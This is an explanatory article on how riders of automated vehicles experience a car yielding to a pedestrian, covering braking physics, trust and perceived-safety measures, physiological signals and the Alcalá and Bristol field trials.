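# Passenger trust and perceived safety when an automated vehicle yields to a pedestrian

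## What happens inside the car when a pedestrian wants to cross

An automated vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes itself. Some still need a person to supervise them, but riders in driverless shuttles and robotaxis have no driving task. Waymo, the leading robotaxi operator in the United States, was making more than 450,000 paid trips a week in four states in January 2026, according to its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's public utilities regulator.

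When a pedestrian wants to cross, a passenger in an ordinary taxi can see the driver turn their head and lift their foot off the accelerator. A rider in an automated vehicle has no driver to watch and no brake to press. The rider's trust (how willing they are to rely on the car at that moment) and perceived safety (how safe they feel) depend on what they can see, feel and hear over a few seconds.

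### Riders and drivers

*J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the standards body SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels: no automation (Level 0), driver assistance (1), partial automation (2), conditional automation (3), high automation (4) and full automation (5). For the person in the car, the main difference between levels is who has to watch the road. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor". At Level 3, the system drives but the person must take over when prompted. At Levels 4 and 5, "system drives, you ride". Today's robotaxis are Level 4, which works only within a limited service area.

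Automatic emergency braking, which many ordinary cars have, does not count as driving automation under the standard, because it acts only briefly and the human remains the driver throughout. The standard also assigns roles by design, so a driver who neglects the job by ignoring the road is still the driver. A Level 4 rider has no such duty and can doze off without neglecting it, as some do. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) opens with a man in Los Angeles who was riding home from a birthday party and woke to find firefighters opening the door.

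A driver who doubts the automation can brake, but a Waymo rider has two buttons instead, "Pull over" and "Call Rider Support". "Pull over" makes the car look for a safe and legal place to stop rather than stop immediately. Waymo told the regulator that support agents typically answer within 60 seconds, in which time a car at 30 km/h travels half a kilometre. ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) describes how a car carrying Elliot Slade on a highway near San Francisco drove through the cones of a construction zone and sped up.

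### One encounter, step by step

In one example, a car travels at 30 km/h towards a marked crossing as a pedestrian walks up to the kerb. The rider is in the back seat.

The car first has to detect the pedestrian. Its cameras and lidar (laser ranging) cover all directions, so it may well do this before the rider could. The car's motion hasn't changed yet, so without a display the rider cannot know whether it has seen the pedestrian. Ryan Powell, then Waymo's head of design research, explained in Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars* that the company's passenger screen draws pedestrians from the actual laser points, with moving arms and legs, because riders liked seeing them. The screen still shows only what its designers chose to include. Perception software sometimes misclassifies road users, and Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) point out in *A transparency paradox* that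 a vague message can hide such errors, while a detailed one exposes even harmless ones, like taking a van for a bus.

The car then predicts whether the pedestrian will cross. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (2026) distinguishes the pedestrian's intention, which is a decision inside their head, from the prediction that they will be on the road a moment later. In *GLANCE-LT*, Vinkestijn and You (2026) found that most methods for making this prediction are right one to two seconds ahead but often wrong at three to four. They also counted what pedestrians in Toronto dashcam footage were doing four seconds before the event. Of those who went on to cross, 73% had their head turned to the road, compared with 37% of those who did not. The share moving towards the road was similar in both groups (38% and 30%). A passenger can use the same cues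 but cannot check their own guess against the car's.

An automated vehicle can detect a pedestrian well before it predicts a collision, and the delay can be fatal. Vinkestijn and You recount from the accident report that a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before hitting them but recognised the coming crash only 1.2 seconds before. For more than four seconds, a screen of detected objects could have shown something in the road while the car was not planning to stop for it.

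The car then either yields or drives on. The rider would most like to know about this decision, but can't tell what it is until the car changes speed. Cars do not always yield. Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, summarised the experience of Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post journalist who recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars driving past as he tried to use a marked crossing in San Francisco. That was two years ago, but a rider who had seen it would have had good reason to watch closely at the next crossing.

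The first physical sign that the car is yielding is braking. Passengers tip forward against the seat belt and see their surroundings pass more slowly. They can tell that the car is slowing, but not necessarily why or whether it will stop in time. If a parked van or the front seat hides the pedestrian, the braking is unexpected. Waymo reserves its sounds for moments like this, when the car brakes suddenly for something the passenger can't see.

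Once the car has stopped, the pedestrian may cross, hesitate or decide not to cross. A message can still be useful at this point. Waymo (2019) gives the example of a car that has stopped for longer than usual while the screen reads "yielding to pedestrians". Another vehicle may also hit the yielding car from behind. Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, reports that a human driver rear-ended a Waymo that, according to the company, was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the human driver for following too closely.

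### Three channels of information

The car communicates in three ways when a pedestrian wants to cross. Its motion is perceptible to everyone, inside and out. An in-cabin display (a screen, projection or voice) informs the rider, and an external display, such as the pedestrian-yielding icon on the roof of a Waymo, informs people on the street.

In *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles*, Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues (2023) describe a test car at the University of Alcalá in Spain that signalled to both passengers and pedestrians. When the car reacted to a pedestrian, a voice in the cabin said "pedestrian detected" and a 16-inch dashboard screen showed live video with a red box around the person. A strip of lights on the front bumper shone red at cruising speed and green once the car began to slow.

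The researchers treated the two displays as independent because the rider cannot see the strip of lights. That is mostly fair, but riders do look at the pedestrian. In one series of cabin images, the passenger looks at the pedestrian after the voice message and then watches them cross the road. If a green light persuades a pedestrian to step out sooner, the rider sees them in front of a moving car sooner, without knowing why.

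### How hard the car has to brake

The motion channel comes with some simple physics. If a car slows evenly from speed *v* to a standstill, its average speed on the way is *v*/2. With a deceleration of *a*, the stop takes *v*/*a* seconds. Multiplying the two gives the stopping distance:

d = v²/(2a), or, turned round, a = v²/(2d)

A car travelling at 30 km/h (8.33 m/s) needs to decelerate at about 0.87 m/s² to stop in 40 metres (v²/2d = 69.4/80).

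The other useful quantity is time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit the pedestrian if it kept its current speed and direction. It equals the distance to the pedestrian divided by the current speed. The table gives its value when braking starts, with the pedestrian at the stopping point.

| Distance left when braking starts | Deceleration needed | Time to collision at that moment | Time until the car stands still |
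|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 0.87 m/s² | 4.8 s | 9.6 s |
| 20 m | 1.74 m/s² | 2.4 s | 4.8 s |
| 8 m | 4.3 m/s² | 0.96 s | 1.9 s |

Izquierdo and colleagues programmed the 40-metre stop as "gentle" and the 20-metre stop as "aggressive". The 8-metre stop requires much harder braking than either, at a little under half the acceleration of gravity. In practice the pedestrian stands slightly beyond the point where the car stops, and two extra metres would add about a quarter of a second to each time to collision. Time to collision also changes as the car slows. In one Alcalá trial, the pedestrian stepped into the lane when the car was 8 metres away and had slowed to 14 km/h, giving a time to collision of about 2.1 seconds.

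The closer the car is to the pedestrian, the more a short delay increases the braking needed to stop. A car travelling at 30 km/h that hesitates for one second at 20 metres has 11.7 metres left and must brake at 3.0 m/s² instead of 1.74. The same hesitation at 40 metres raises the figure only from 0.87 to 1.1 m/s². Speed matters even more because the required deceleration rises with the square of speed. From 50 km/h, stopping in 20 metres takes 4.8 m/s², even with no hesitation.

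The gentle stop has to begin 4.8 seconds ahead, and forecasts of what a pedestrian will do are poor that far out. In the tests by Vinkestijn and You, the best system had an F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed crossers and false alarms) of 0.78 when predicting one second ahead and 0.66 at four. A car that always brakes early will sometimes slow for people who never step off the kerb, which its rider may find puzzling. If the car waits for a more reliable forecast, it brakes harder, and the rider spends a couple of seconds wondering whether it will brake at all.

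### From the routine stop to the emergency

An encounter is safety-critical if a failure to brake could injure someone. By that definition, almost every stop for a pedestrian is safety-critical, even a routine one. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigator, describes a more serious encounter near a school in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026. A nine-year-old got out of a car in a queue of traffic and hurried across the road between two stopped vehicles. A Waymo coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h) braked but hit the child, who reported minor injuries.

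Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that its car was moving at less than 6 mph when it hit a child near a school, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to the company's own model. NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the car was cautious enough before the collision, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby.

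Nobody was riding in that car. A passenger would have had almost nothing to explain the braking. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph at a steady 7 m/s², for example, takes about 0.7 seconds and less than four metres. That is too short for a spoken message, so any explanation has to come afterwards.

Most experiments stage routine stops, since researchers cannot put a pedestrian in real danger to study the rider's reaction. Even the "aggressive" stop at Alcalá needed only two fifths of the deceleration of the 8-metre stop. To preserve some sense of risk, the team didn't tell participants that the car would stop regardless of what the pedestrian did, and it began with a run in which the car drove over the crossing without yielding.

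### Trust, perceived safety and calibration

For a rider, trust means being willing to rely on the vehicle when its failure could cause harm. In their review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". They distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is behaviour. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in Automated Vehicles*, still found no general agreement on how to define or measure trust.

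The distinction between trusting the automation and relying on it matters more for riders than for drivers. A rider who stops trusting the car twenty metres before a crossing still relies on it, whereas a driver would take over.

Perceived safety is how safe a person feels or judges a situation to be, which can differ from the actual risk. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a stop that a father and Waymo judged in opposite ways. Ben Fisher's two-year-old daughter fell on a San Francisco crossing just as a Waymo moved off from a stop sign. Fisher rushed in front of the car with the stroller, and it stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away. He believed the child could easily have been killed. Waymo says the car had detected them both and had already stopped before the stroller was in front of it. Fisher had noticed the car's yield signal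 but did not wait to see whether it would stop. He also said that a passenger in the car had reported the incident to the company, so the passenger may not have felt safe either.

Trust calibration is the match between how much people trust a system and how reliable it is. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust when trust falls short of them. Overtrust can lead to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust can lead to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Calibration can also be specific to a situation. A rider might reasonably trust a car to stop for an adult at a marked crossing but be less sure it will stop for a child between parked vehicles.

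Too little trust makes riders anxious, leads them to ask the car to pull over needlessly, and can put them off a service that might be safer than the alternative. The harm from too much trust is less obvious, because the rider isn't responsible for braking. But riders who trust the car blindly may be unbelted when it makes an emergency stop, or fail to report a near miss that the operator needed to know about. They may also put the same trust in a Level 2 car, where the driver has to watch the road.

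Walker and colleagues stress that passengers need experience of many situations, including malfunctions, to calibrate their trust well. Ordinary rides provide mostly uneventful stops, and a passenger learns little about the 8-metre case from a hundred of those. These rides also give researchers little behaviour to observe, because everyone in the back seat relies on the car to the same degree, whatever they think of it. Researchers therefore have to measure trust with questionnaires or physiological signals.

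## How researchers measure trust and perceived safety

Three research teams had people experience an automated car stopping for a pedestrian and then rate it. Izquierdo and colleagues asked passengers in Alcalá about their confidence in the car. In *Cyclist and pedestrian trust in automated vehicles*, Parkin, Crawford and colleagues (2022) asked people in Bristol how much they had trusted the car. In *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, Bellet, Laurent and colleagues (2022) asked people in a Lyon simulator how safe the car's braking was.

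| Study | What participants rated | Scale | When they answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcalá | "your confidence in the vehicle" | 1 (no confidence) to 7 (total confidence) | Right after each run |
| Bristol | "how much you trusted the AV during the manoeuvre" | 0 (no trust) to 10 (complete trust) | Right after each manoeuvre |
| Lyon | "the safety of its braking behaviour" | 0 (totally unsafe) to 100 (totally safe) | After each stop, with the simulation frozen |

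The three scales measure different things, so converting their ratings to percentages doesn't make them comparable. A 6 at Alcalá is five steps up out of six, or 83%. People sitting in the Bristol car gave it an average of 7.9, or 79%, when it stopped for a pedestrian at a zebra crossing. A rating of 80 at Lyon would fall between the two. But one person could rate the same stop very differently on the three scales. Suppose the car brakes late and hard and ends up two metres from the pedestrian. A rider who never doubted that it would stop might give it a 7 for confidence, an 8 for trust during the manoeuvre and a 30 for the safety of its braking.

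Ratings also depend on what else participants have experienced. The Lyon participants experienced emergency stops among the ordinary ones, which probably made the ordinary stops seem better. In Bristol, the lowest average rating (7.3) was for driving over an empty crossing in the simulator. This was always the first manoeuvre, and the researchers noticed that the noise and acceleration of setting off had surprised participants. The score rose on the second lap. The rating for the crossing had therefore also reflected participants' reaction to setting off.

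Bellet and colleagues chose a 0–100 scale to get continuous numbers for statistical tests that compare averages. Izquierdo and colleagues used a test that ranks the changes in each person's answers by size, which does not require those changes to follow a bell curve. The finer scale is convenient, but few people can tell a safety level of 71 from 74.

Comparisons within each study are more reliable than comparisons between them. If each study's participants rate both gentle and harder braking, and gentle braking gets higher confidence ratings at Alcalá and higher safety ratings at Lyon, the two results agree in direction, but we can't tell which effect is larger. Dividing each difference by the spread of the answers gives a common unit, but one result still measures confidence and the other perceived safety.

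### Lasting trust and trust in one situation

People have opinions about automated cars before they ride in one. In *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022) describe three layers of trust from earlier research. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust, learned trust comes from what they know of the system, and situational trust depends on the circumstances of the moment. *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2023) measured the three separately. Participants answered six questions about dispositional trust and ten about initial learned trust before a simulated drive, then gave a single trust rating from 0 to 10 every 25 seconds during it.

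The Alcalá team also measured lasting trust by asking participants, before and after the whole trial, how confident they were in using automated vehicles. Of the 32 participants, 18 reported more confidence afterwards, 13 reported the same and one reported less.

The layers are hard to separate in practice. In *Perceived Comfort and Safety in Automated Driving based on Physiological Signals*, Scharringa (2025) analysed a test-track experiment in which riders who had reported low trust in automated vehicles beforehand consistently rated the individual encounters lower. If one group in an experiment happens to contain more sceptics, the display that group saw will look worse. This is the main reason for using a within-subjects design, where each person experiences every condition and serves as their own comparison.

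Stapel and colleagues had 30 people drive a Toyota with driver assistance on Dutch roads and asked them every 40 seconds how much they trusted the automation and how much they trusted the situation. Trust in the situation was 8.2 points higher on a 100-point scale, presumably because the drivers also trusted themselves to step in. A rider can't step in, so a driver's rating of how a situation will turn out is a poor guide to what a rider would feel in the same situation.

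### The standard questionnaires

The best-known trust scale is a checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has twelve statements, which people rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable". Some researchers reverse-score the distrust answers and average all twelve. Others report separate scores for trust and distrust. *Acceptance and Trust* (2023) does this, treating the two as independent dimensions, and calls the scale the current standard for automated vehicles. Separate scores can show that a rider is both trusting and wary, which seems realistic for someone who has taken only a few robotaxi rides.

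The checklist was not written for cars yielding to pedestrians. Words like "deceptive" imply bad intentions, while a passenger is more likely to worry that the car hasn't seen someone. Agreeing with "I am familiar with the system" raises the trust score, although a person can be familiar with a car that brakes badly. The checklist is also long for repeated use. *Intelligent Mobility in the City* (2021), an online video experiment from Ulm University, used a seven-item German version after each of twelve videos, so each participant still rated 84 trust items. Shortened versions also make averages from different studies harder to compare.

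Körber's *Trust in Automation* questionnaire has 19 statements, rated from 1 to 5, in six groups. The groups cover the system's reliability, how understandable and predictable it is, familiarity, the developers' intentions, the person's general propensity to trust, and trust itself. The propensity statements, which *Acceptance and Trust* also used, include "Automated systems generally work well" and the reverse-scored "One should be careful with unknown automated systems". Separating the groups is useful for research on in-cabin displays, because a display could make the car easier to understand without making anyone trust it more.

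Only two statements measure trust itself, and researchers often use them alone or with one other group of statements. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) used the two trust statements and four on predictability. Among participants whose display kept adapting to their ratings, average trust rose from 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 over three days, which left little room to detect further improvement.

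For a single encounter, the most suitable of these instruments is probably the Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving, which Holthausen, Wintersberger, Walker and Riener introduced in 2020. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) lists its six items, which participants rated from 1 to 7 right after watching a video of one situation:

- "I trusted the automation in this situation."
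- "I would have performed better than the AV in this situation."
- The vehicle drove well enough for the person to do something else.
- "The situation was risky."
- "The AV made a safe judgment in this situation."
- "The AV reacted appropriately to the environment."

Agreement with the second and fourth items indicates low trust, so researchers who want a single score subtract those answers from 8 before averaging. This can make trust look lower after an emergency stop, even when the car did nothing wrong. Suppose a child runs into the road, and a rider strongly agrees that the situation was risky but gives the most trusting answer to every other item. The risk item contributes 1 instead of 7, and the average drops from 7 to 6. It is therefore worth reporting the six answers separately. The second item also assumes that the person can drive, which is not true of every robotaxi rider.

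Colley and colleagues measured perceived safety with four word pairs, each rated on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. The usual pairs are anxious–relaxed, agitated–calm, unsafe–safe and timid–confident, and the score is their average. Zero is neutral, so a negative score means people felt unsafe overall. Three of the pairs describe feelings, and only unsafe–safe comes close to a judgement of the situation. A relaxed rider who hasn't noticed that the car is heading for a pedestrian would therefore score well. The Lyon question has the opposite bias, since a participant can judge a stop to be safe while still feeling shaken by it.

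Riders don't separate safety from comfort very clearly. In the test-track data, Scharringa found that riders' ratings of how safe they felt during the ride correlated at 0.77 with how safe they felt around the pedestrian or other obstacle, and at 0.79 with how comfortable they found the vehicle's movement, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A rider who reports feeling unsafe may partly be reacting to uncomfortable vehicle movement.

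### Before and after the stop

Researchers can measure comfort during the drive, before riders know that the car has stopped without hurting anyone. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025) put 32 people in a moving simulator that reproduced drives from a test track. The car took a right-hand bend and then stopped at a stop sign, in either a calm or a "dynamic" style, with or without a pedestrian crossing. Throughout each run, participants rated their comfort by turning a knob between 0 (extremely uncomfortable) and 10 (extremely comfortable), with 5 as neutral.

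Comfort fell during cornering and braking, then recovered as the ride continued, sometimes to above neutral. A question asked after the recovery could easily have recorded the relief instead of the discomfort. The pedestrian made no difference when the car drove calmly but doubled the drop in comfort when it drove dynamically. The car moved the same way with and without the pedestrian, apart from waiting for them to cross, so the extra discomfort must have come from seeing someone in front of the car.

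Ratings at fixed intervals don't solve the problem. A stop from 30 km/h in 20 metres takes 4.8 seconds, so with a prompt every 25 seconds, only about one stop in five would have a prompt during the braking. Continuous ratings cover the whole stop but are hard to give. In the study by Stapel and colleagues, drivers squeezed a pressure sensor with their thumb whenever they perceived risk. Half of the 30 sometimes forgot to press, half sometimes pressed late, and only eight had no difficulty. (They were also driving, and a rider with free hands may do better.)

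Ratings given after the event can still be useful. Van Elburg and colleagues cite an earlier simulator experiment in which the hardest finger press during an event corresponded well to the risk rating people gave afterwards. People may remember the worst moment fairly accurately, even if a single rating cannot show when it came or how long it lasted.

How a question is asked can also affect the answers. Izquierdo and colleagues asked passengers whether the audiovisual interface had "improved the level of confidence in the vehicle". The answers ran from "not at all" to "very much", with an extra option for people who had not noticed the display, so passengers could not report that it had made them less confident. The answers to the team's other question, which measured confidence with and without the display, are much better evidence because that question doesn't mention the display.

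Repeated questions about trust also lead participants to watch how the car deals with pedestrians. Bristol participants who completed the full programme gave 35 trust ratings, and each question began by describing what the car had just done, so they were reminded of its encounters with pedestrians before rating their trust. Lyon participants judged 32 stops, 16 of them as passengers, and knew in advance that they would be rating the braking. An ordinary rider looking at their phone may not notice the difference between two braking patterns that these participants could tell apart.

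Instructions can have the same effect. To keep participants engaged, van Elburg and colleagues falsely told them before the last four runs that the car might now hit a pedestrian. One participant then found a run more aggressive than before and was surprised to learn that it was identical.

Participants may also give higher scores out of politeness. Most ratings in Scharringa's data were positive, and several riders reported feeling very safe even when the car was driven aggressively. Scharringa suspected that some were giving the answer they thought was wanted. This is a particular risk when participants know the researchers, and the participants at Alcalá included university staff, friends and relatives.

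### Takeovers and gaze

Measuring behaviour avoids some of the problems with self-reports. If people say they trust a car but keep a foot over the brake, the position of the foot is arguably better evidence of how much they trust it. Stapel and colleagues found that drivers using adaptive cruise control had their feet on or above the pedals 65.8% of the time.

Riders have no pedals, so researchers often ask whether they would have taken over if they could. After each video in the Ulm experiment, viewers moved a slider from 0 to 100% to show how likely they would have been to take over. The average was 26% when the display worked and 47% when it failed to mark a crossing pedestrian. The failure also lowered trust from 4.76 to 4.34 on the seven-point scale. Measured in standard deviations, the change in takeover willingness was about twice the change in trust (0.65 against 0.29). The slider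 may be more sensitive because it concerns one concrete decision, while the trust scale covers the whole system.

The Ulm researchers warn that stated willingness may not match what people would do in a real car. Responses can also be hard to interpret, because a viewer who would have braked earlier may distrust the automation or just prefer a gentler stop. To address this, the team also asked viewers what they would have done differently, such as braking sooner, braking harder or driving more slowly.

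*An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) used takeover choices to measure trust before and after the outcome. Participants said whether they would take over, saw what the vehicle did, and could then change their choice. The researchers counted how often the first choice agreed with the vehicle's decision and how often participants switched after seeing it. Unlike a rating given after the stop, the first choice can't be influenced by knowing the outcome.

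Researchers could count how often real riders press a stop button, but presses may be too rare to be a useful measure. Van Elburg and colleagues' simulator had a big red emergency stop button, and none of the 32 participants pressed it or mentioned wanting to. A count of presses would have suggested that everyone was equally at ease, even though the comfort knob showed clear discomfort.

Gaze is another possible measure, since a worried rider might watch the road more. *Physiological measurements in social acceptance of self driving technologies* tracked the eyes of 38 volunteers as the same vehicle drove either under human control or by itself, and found significant differences in eye movement patterns. But a difference in gaze doesn't show its cause. A rider may look at a pedestrian out of fear or curiosity, or because a voice has just announced one.

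### Skin conductance, heart rate and pupils

Researchers can measure body signals without asking the rider anything, and the most common signal in this research is skin conductance. When something arouses a person, the nervous system activates their sweat glands, and moist skin conducts electricity better. Two electrodes on the fingers detect the change. The signal has a slowly changing baseline, which varies a lot between people, and quick peaks, which researchers count and measure.

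Skin conductance rises with surprise, mental effort and motion sickness as well as fear, so it indicates arousal rather than fear specifically. Heart rate has to be measured over a longer period, so it is less suitable for an event lasting a few seconds. Pupils widen under stress but also react to light. Eye trackers also pose practical problems. Stapel and colleagues could not use theirs with ten of their 30 drivers, who needed their own glasses.

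Scharringa analysed data from 32 riders, aged 18 to 82, who travelled around a closed track in Germany in a supposedly automated car that a professional driver controlled (a "Wizard-of-Oz" setup). Two of the five scenes on each lap involved a real pedestrian. The driver approached one of these scenes at 30 km/h on calm laps and 50 km/h on aggressive laps, with maximum accelerations along the road of 1.5 and 5 m/s² respectively. After most scenes, the car stopped and riders rated their safety and comfort on five-point scales.

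Skin conductance agreed with the questionnaires when Scharringa analysed all the laps together. The more skin conductance peaks a rider had in a 30-second scene, the less safe they said they had felt around the pedestrian or other obstacle (a correlation of −0.51). But nearly all such correlations disappeared when he analysed calm and aggressive driving separately. The signal reflected the driving style, but hardly reflected how safe riders felt within each style. Whether the pedestrian crossed made no significant difference to the ratings or the signal.

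A machine-learning model produced similar results. Using skin conductance alone, it correctly distinguished calm from aggressive driving 88.6% of the time. When predicting how safe a new rider had felt around the obstacle, it got the exact answer only 35% of the time, while giving the most common answer for everyone would have been right 45% of the time. The model did better than this baseline on the rarer, negative answers. Its accuracy rose to 58% after some training on each rider's own data, which suggests that the relationship between skin conductance and perceived safety varies from person to person.

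The order of the laps is another reason for caution. The calm laps were always first and third, and the aggressive laps second and fourth, while skin conductance tended to climb over the course of the experiment. Scharringa subtracted a straight-line trend to correct for this, but a random order would have been safer.

In *Passenger Response to Driving Style in an Autonomous Vehicle*, Dillen (2019) tested passengers in a real automated car and found stronger bodily responses when the car stopped than in events without a stop. These responses were also associated with the comfort and anxiety that passengers reported. However, Scharringa's review includes one study that found no link between skin conductance and discomfort, and another that found skin conductance was linked to trust on the road but not in a simulator.

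Individual risky events are even harder to detect from physiological signals. Stapel and colleagues found that skin conductance gave the clearest response to moments of risk, but it stood out from the baseline in fewer than half of them. Heart rate and pupil size rose only during strong braking and when the lane-departure system intervened. A neural network could not identify single risky events from the signals. This seriously limits the use of these signals in studies of a single stop at a crossing.

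Facial expressions were an even poorer measure in the experiment by van Elburg and colleagues. The software could analyse 24 faces, of which 15 showed no detectable reaction to the critical event. Eight of the other nine looked happy at some point, four looked surprised, and fear was never the dominant expression. Perhaps people smile when they are nervous, or laugh at having been startled in a simulator. The team predicted riders' reported discomfort more successfully from skin conductance combined with the car's motion, although the motion alone may account for much of that success.

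### Why a higher trust score may not be better

Most experiments on displays and braking treat higher trust as success. That makes sense if riders trust the car less than they should, but if they already trust it too much, a display that raises their trust further makes the problem worse. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the trust score alone, because a rating of 6 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular failure rate.

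To measure calibration, researchers also need to know how reliable the car is, and preferably to vary its reliability. Suppose that riders without a display rate their trust in a car at 5 out of 7 whether it handles pedestrians well or badly. Display A raises their trust to 6 in both cases. Display B raises it to 5.5 when the car performs well and lowers it to 3 when it performs badly. Average trust is higher with display A, but only display B helps riders tell whether the car handles pedestrians well.

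The Ulm experiment came closer to this than most because its display sometimes failed. Viewers trusted the car less when the display failed, which looks like good calibration. But the car braked safely in every video, and viewers had been told about its emergency braking. The experiment could not show whether a car that fails to mark a pedestrian on its display is also more likely to fail to brake, so it is unclear whether viewers were right to trust it less.

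Colley and colleagues instead made higher ratings the goal. An algorithm adjusted 16 features of the display, such as the size and transparency of its symbols, to raise trust and perceived safety while reducing mental effort. Ratings were higher when the algorithm kept running for all three days. But it changed only the graphics, not how well the simulated car drove. If hiding the car's mistakes had raised ratings, the algorithm would have tended to select displays that hid them.

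## Field experiments with automated cars at crossings

In a field experiment, the rider feels real braking and sees a real person in front of the car. Few teams have run one at a crossing, partly because the experiment requires a working automated car, a quiet or closed road and many staff. A trial in Alcalá tested whether gentler braking and an in-cabin display made riders more confident, and one in Bristol compared riders' trust at an empty crossing with their trust when the car stopped for someone. In both trials a computer drove the car, whereas many similar experiments secretly use a human driver.

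### The Alcalá trial

Izquierdo and colleagues ran their experiment on a single-lane road on a university campus, in sunshine. In each pair of participants, one sat in the front passenger seat while the other played the pedestrian, and they swapped after five runs. The team analysed the answers of 18 men and 14 women, with an average age of about 40.

The pedestrian waited on the pavement with their back to the crossing. When the car reached a certain point, a staff member asked them to turn round and walk towards the road. They then decided for themselves whether and when to cross.

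The car made the gentle stop (from 40 metres, at 0.87 m/s²) and the hard one (from 20 metres, at 1.74 m/s²) twice each, once with the displays off and once with them on, in random order. Braking always began at the programmed distance, so everyone experienced the same four stops.

The car's position also triggered the displays. When the displays were on, a voice announced "autonomous mode activated" as the car set off. When braking began, the "pedestrian detected" message played and the live video appeared with a flashing red border. Once the car had stopped, the voice announced that autonomous mode was off. Because riders heard three messages, any gain in confidence may not have come from the one about the pedestrian.

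The team hoped to create suspense by opening with a run in which the car didn't stop, but the suspense probably didn't last for everyone. Those who rode second had already stood at the kerb and watched the car stop four times, with the runs in the same order. Their confidence as riders still didn't differ significantly from that of the people who rode first, although with about 16 people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

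### Confidence after gentle and hard stops

The team published how many riders gave each answer, so readers can calculate the averages. Riders also rated the braking on a scale from "too conservative" through "adequate" to "too aggressive".

| Braking | Displays | Average confidence (1–7) | Riders answering 6 or 7 | Found the braking conservative / adequate / aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | Off | 5.9 | 21 of 32 | 12 / 20 / 0 |
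| Hard | Off | 5.0 | 8 of 32 | 1 / 7 / 24 |
| Gentle | On | 6.2 | 25 of 32 | 6 / 25 / 1 |
| Hard | On | 5.5 | 16 of 32 | 0 / 11 / 21 |

Gentle braking raised riders' confidence by 0.9 points with the displays off and 0.6 with them on, and both differences were statistically significant. The displays raised confidence by a significant 0.5 points in hard stops, but the 0.2-point rise in gentle stops could have been chance. Riders were significantly more confident after a gentle stop without the displays than after a hard stop with them. At least in this trial, braking earlier raised confidence more than telling riders about the pedestrian did.

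Izquierdo and colleagues suggest that a gentle stop shows riders early enough that the car will yield, so the display adds nothing, while in a hard stop the display confirms that the car has detected the pedestrian. This is plausible, but the ratings don't establish it. Without the displays, 11 riders gave the maximum rating of 7 after the gentle stop, so the displays could not have raised their ratings. Only five gave the maximum after the hard stop.

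The researchers also didn't test whether the display helped more in hard stops than in gentle ones. One effect was significant and the other wasn't, but they differ by only about 0.3 points, which could be due to chance. When asked how much the display had improved their confidence, riders gave slightly higher ratings after gentle stops (an average of 4.8 out of 7) than after hard ones (4.4). The question was leading, but equally so in both cases.

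On gentle stops, the display did halve the number of riders who found the braking conservative, from 12 to six, although the car braked in exactly the same way. The overall shift in the ratings was significant, but the researchers don't discuss this effect. A car that slows down 40 metres before a crossing can seem too cautious, and the display gave riders a reason for the early braking. An operator that wants its cars to brake early might therefore find a display useful even if it doesn't raise confidence.

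Riders had no strong preference between the picture and the voice. After gentle stops, 15 found the combination most helpful, nine chose the voice alone and seven the picture alone. After hard stops, 12 chose the combination, nine the voice alone and ten the picture alone.

### Did the screen make the difference?

The team turned on the in-cabin screen and the bumper lights together, so the screen's apparent effect might have come from the lights changing the pedestrian's behaviour. With the lights on, pedestrians' average confidence that the car would yield rose from 5.3 to 6.2 in gentle stops and from 4.7 to 5.3 in hard ones. A pedestrian who steps out without hesitating might reassure or alarm the rider.

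When the lights were on, pedestrians stepped into the lane significantly earlier if the car braked gently, but not if it braked hard. Yet riders' confidence rose significantly in the hard stops, so earlier crossings are unlikely to explain that increase. They could more easily explain why the gentle braking seemed less conservative, since a rider who sees someone already on the road has less reason to wonder why the car is slowing. Testing the screen and the lights separately would have required eight kinds of stop instead of four.

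A similar problem affects the comparison of gentle and hard braking. Pedestrians crossed earlier when the car braked gently, so riders saw different pedestrian behaviour as well as feeling different braking. The hard stop also began 20 metres later, which at 30 km/h gave riders another 2.4 seconds with no sign that the car would yield. They may have disliked this wait more than the hard braking.

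The display did not shorten the wait, because its message appeared only when the car began braking. A screen that marked the pedestrian at 40 metres, while the car was still at full speed, might have raised riders' confidence more, but it might also have worried them by showing a person the car wasn't yet slowing for.

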